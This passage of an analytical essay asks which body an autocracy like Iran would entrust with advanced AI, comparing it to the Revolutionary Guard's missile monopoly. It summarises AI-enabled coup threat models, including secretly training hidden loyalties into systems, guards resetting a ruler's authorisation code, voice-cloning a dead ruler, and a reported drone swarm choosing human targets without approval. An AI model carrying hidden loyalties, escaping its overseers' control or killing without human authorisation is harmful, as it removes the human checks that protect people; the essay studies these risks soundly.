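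The history of the missiles supports this only in part, since the Guard has them largely because it had them first. That suggests a less dramatic prediction, which may well be better, that whichever body first does something useful with AI will keep it and the ruler will approve the arrangement afterwards. The country's most important arsenal began with eight Libyan missiles that didn't look significant, and a database that provincial units are patching with Claude's help could be a similar beginning.

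Control of Iran's data centres could show whether loyalty or experience matters more in deciding who gets advanced AI. Control of surveillance can't, because the most committed force also has years of practice at watching people. If loyalty matters most, the Guard should take over the data centres as they become more valuable, whereas universities and ministries should keep them if experience matters more. Civilians appear to have kept them so far, but investment has been so low that the Guard would have gained little by taking them.

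Anthropic's cases from other autocracies fit the second prediction somewhat better. Mali's platform went to its existing intelligence service. The Chinese users included a municipal cyber police unit and a local state security bureau, both automating work they already did. But a company searching its own accounts for misuse is much more likely to find police and spies than a private system in a president's palace.

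Iran's example alone can't settle the question, especially since the war with Iraq influenced its choice so strongly. A fair test would compare many autocracies and record which body first used AI for security, which body holds the best systems ten years later, and whether the ruler ever moved those systems to another body.

### How is AI different from a missile?

A missile can be in only one place at a time, so a ruler can count his missiles and know roughly who has them. He can't do this with an AI model, because it can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. It would fit on a portable drive, and copying it at 100 megabytes a second would take less than three hours. An engineer could give the Guard's model to the Artesh, and the Guard might not notice, because it would still have its own copy.

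This weakens the prediction, because entrusting a model to a loyal force doesn't reliably keep it from anyone else. Chips are much more like missiles than models are, because they are expensive and hard for Iran to replace, need a lot of power and cooling, and sit in buildings that soldiers can guard. A ruler who wanted a monopoly on AI would therefore do better to guard the data centres than the model files.

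Because AI models can be copied, an autocrat also has options he never had with missiles. He could give the same model to two agencies and have each watch the other, if he had enough chips for both. He could possibly also split control of one system so that no agency could use it alone.

The Guard's first missile team got started after a few months of training, but building a leading AI model takes specialised researchers and enormous amounts of computing power. Most of the Iranians who could help build one are civilians who might prefer to work abroad. A ruler who chose a loyal but less able force would therefore give up much more competence with AI than with Scuds.

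The disadvantage of entrusting AI to a mediocre force may shrink as models improve, because the force will need fewer experts to use them well. The Qom unit produced working surveillance tools with Claude doing much of the engineering. The Yemeni cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code, although its one known rocket test seems to have failed. A mediocre force would still find it far harder to train a new model from scratch.

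Ballistic missiles have no civilian use, so keeping them in the Guard's tunnels did not hurt Iran's economy. If Iran let only the Guard use AI, its factories, clinics and tax offices would have to do without it. Most rulers will want ordinary AI to spread, so the prediction that they will reserve AI for a force like the Guard can apply only to particular systems, such as those that read officials' messages or direct armed drones.

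Iran's leaders may be less bothered by the economic cost than most leaders would be. Filterwatch argues that security drives Iran's AI policy because the country has neither a strong private sector nor close ties to the world economy. But they would still have to choose between a wealthier country and a tighter monopoly on AI, a choice they never faced with missiles.

### Could AI watch the officers?

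Missiles are almost useless for detecting a plot, but AI might be very good at it. The Malian platform was designed to infer secret meetings from phone data and recognise a speaker's voice on different SIM cards. A ruler could use the same features to monitor his colonels. He could learn, for example, that two commanders with no official reason to meet had spent an evening in the same village, or that one of them had bought a second phone.

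Acting on such information is harder. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "calibration dilemma". Any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for raising the alarm. If the threshold is low, the regime punishes harmless people and makes enemies of them, but if it is high, real threats get through.

Suppose 20 out of 10,000 officers are plotting. A sensitive system might flag 90 percent of the plotters and 2 percent of the loyal officers, or 18 plotters and about 200 loyal officers. Arresting them all would give the remaining officers a strong reason to start their own plot. A stricter setting might flag only ten loyal officers but miss ten of the plotters. Anastasopoulos and Lian find that rulers swing between tightening and loosening, and give China as their example.

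The data may also get worse as people learn what the system looks for. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Citizens who fear repression change their behaviour, so AI has less useful information to learn from. The abstract discusses citizens in general, but the effect should be even stronger among officers, whose careers already depend on seeming loyal.

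Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that autocrats still rely on enforcers, who can shirk, defect or disobey. Even if the system's warning correctly named the commander of the Guard, the Supreme Leader would need armed men willing to detain him.

Whoever runs the system sets the threshold for flagging someone and decides which names reach the ruler. The Guard would be tempted to set a low threshold for the Artesh and a high one for itself. So a ruler has more reason to care who holds this kind of AI than who holds the missiles, and he shouldn't give it to the force that most needs watching. Ali Khamenei seems to have reasoned similarly when he repeatedly put Artesh officers in charge of his central counterintelligence office.

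### Could AI replace the people a coup needs?

Quinlivan stressed that coup plotters need other people to go along with them. Very capable AI could reduce the number they need. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar developed this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. Davidson also discusses the report in a 2025 AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Today soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials and workers can stay at home. If AI and robots did those jobs, a small group could take power without winning the people over.

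The Forethought report describes several routes to such a coup:

- A head of state could have military and government AI built to obey him personally, instead of the law.
- Someone could secretly train a loyalty into a system, which would then appear to serve the state until it was needed for a coup.
- A small group could have exclusive access to far better AI than anyone else, and use it to plan, hack and design weapons.

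An autocrat would like AI that obeys only him, and Iran's Supreme Leader already has the legal authority to demand it. But the engineers he relied on to build it could make it obey their own commander. If he downloaded a foreign model instead, he would have the same worry about its developers. Giving one force exclusive access to advanced AI would be the closest parallel to the Guard's monopoly on ballistic missiles, but AI would be far more useful than missiles in a coup.

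*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator could build a completely loyal army and police force of drones and robots, but also that automated militaries could make coups more likely. It adds that enemies would find cyberattacks especially attractive, because an attacker could take control of a country's forces as well as disable them. Iran's leaders would have to take this risk seriously, because Israeli intelligence has thoroughly penetrated the country.

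*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that human soldiers and police currently restrain a government in two ways. The government can't antagonise them too much, because they might overthrow it or let others do so, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both restraints. That is part of its appeal to an autocrat, since a machine that really obeyed him would free him from the guardianship dilemma.

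Advanced AI would make a coup easier if a guard force controlled it. A guard commander who wants to overthrow the ruler has to persuade his own officers, and some of them may refuse or report him, which protects the ruler. If drones and software replaced those officers, the commander would have fewer people to persuade. In the earlier numerical example, where a coup had a 50 percent chance of success, the ruler could keep his officers loyal in peacetime with positions worth just over 5. If AI raised that chance to 80 percent, he would have to offer more than 8.

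The cases that Anthropic found are still far from an automated force that could hold a capital city. The Iranian units used AI to write software and analyse posts. A team of Russian freelancers went further and designed a drone swarm whose onboard model could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

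Some scholars doubt that autonomous AI would help autocrats. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that it would make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states depend on security services that can threaten people with prison or worse, but an AI system can't be punished and could move itself across borders. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) also disputes the idea that AI gives autocracies a one-sided advantage. If these papers are right, a cautious ruler might refuse to entrust fully autonomous AI to anyone and use only systems that advise human decision-makers.

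### Who would make the best custodian?

An autocrat could give his most powerful AI to the regular army, a parallel force, a civilian body or his own office. The comparison below is an inference from Iran's experience and the arguments about AI.

| Custodian | Loyalty to the ruler | Competence | Ability to keep rivals out | Danger when he dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular army | Doubtful, since many officers could serve a new regime | Fair, but depends on its budget | Good on its own bases | Could back a rival or take power itself |
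| Parallel force | Strong towards the regime, less certain towards him | Good at surveillance and weapons, weaker at research | Very good | Could choose his successor |
| Civilian ministry or company | Mixed; engineers can leave or leak | Usually the best | Poor against armed men | Low by itself, but others may try to seize the system |
| Ruler's own office | Strongest | Limited by its small staff | Depends on its guards | Aides may use the system in his name, or nobody may be able to use it |

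The regular army is the least likely choice for a ruler who already distrusts it. But Iran's leaders let their regular army, the Artesh, keep its bombers, and they could let it have AI for air defence or logistics while giving another body control of the system that monitors officers.

A ruler who gave his best AI to a parallel force would be well protected against the regular army and an uprising, which makes such a force look like the natural choice. But he would have little protection against the force itself, because it is loyal mostly to the regime rather than to him. In 2026, the Guard had strong reason to save the Islamic Republic but much less reason to give Mojtaba Khamenei a free hand.

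Civilian engineers would probably run the system best, and they couldn't seize power by force. But they could sabotage the system, copy it or secretly make it loyal to someone other than the ruler. They would also need armed protection, as the engineers at Iran's enrichment plants already do. A Guard commander who seized an enrichment plant would still need its engineers, but one who seized a data centre might need fewer of them, because the AI could explain how to run it.

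The ruler's own office could much more plausibly run AI than missiles. Ali Khamenei's staff couldn't have hidden and fuelled hundreds of missiles, but a few dozen people can run software. AI also lets a small staff do more. Anthropic describes a Chinese intelligence operation on religious affairs that once employed many teams of analysts and is now one office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. With a similar tool, a ruler's office could check the Guard's reports against everyone else's without relying on the Guard's analysts.

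A ruler's office is easy to destroy. The strike of 28 February 2026 left Khamenei's in ruins, and any AI system that only his staff could operate might have been lost with it. A backup in another city would help, but someone would have to guard that too.

An autocracy would probably divide responsibility for advanced AI among several groups. Civilians would build or adapt the models, the guard force would run the ones used for surveillance and combat, and the ruler's office would receive the reports and keep the formal right to approve the most serious actions. Most of Iran's strategic weapons programmes are already organised in roughly this way. In quiet times, this arrangement should suit everyone involved fairly well.

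### What if the ruler dies while a guard force holds the system?

In a hypothetical autocracy, the guard force runs an AI system that reads officials' messages, tracks their movements and directs a fleet of armed drones. Only the ruler can approve action against senior figures, using a code he keeps. An air strike then kills him and most of his staff.

The guards will probably know first because their system picks up the emergency calls. They could keep the news quiet for several hours, which is a long time when everyone else is still waiting for instructions.

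If the ruler died without sharing the code, the drones might stay on the ground or continue following their last instructions, depending on how the engineers designed them. But the guards maintain the servers, and administrators can often reset passwords. Unless the engineers designed the lock to keep administrators out, the code would restrain the guards only while the ruler was alive to notice if they removed it.

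In this scenario, a council has to choose a successor within a few days. In March 2026, Guard commanders reportedly threatened some members of Iran's Assembly of Experts. The commanders in the scenario would also know which members were wavering, whom those members had telephoned and what they most feared losing, so they would need fewer threats and could target each one more precisely.

Meanwhile the army's generals are trying to work out who is winning. The guards can read many of their messages and send false ones. Anthropic found that somebody working alongside one of the two Iranian units had cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared narratives in advance for the Supreme Leader's succession. That was propaganda, but voice cloning could also produce a recording of a dead ruler naming his heir. A new ruler who stayed in hiding and communicated by text or audio would also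 be easy to imitate. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this to Mojtaba Khamenei.

What happens next depends on how much the system can do. If it can only watch and advise, the guards still need people to make arrests, run the ministries and accept the new ruler as legitimate. They would probably pick a weak successor and govern through him. If it can also fight and administer the country, they could manage without most of those people and might not install a successor. In a country like Iran they might still want one, because people who believe in clerical rule may not obey a general even if he has drones.

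The guards could also fall out among themselves. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied, so two rival commanders can each have one. The commander who holds the data centre can run his copy at full strength, which gives the other a strong reason to cut power to the centre or blow it up. A succession dispute could then destroy the capability both sides wanted.

To take back control, a new ruler would need his own copy of the model, chips to run it on and engineers who answered to him. His predecessor could have left him these by keeping a second system in another agency, under people with no ties to the guards. But the predecessor would have had to set it up while the guards were reading his officials' messages, and the guards might well have taken it as a sign that he no longer trusted them.
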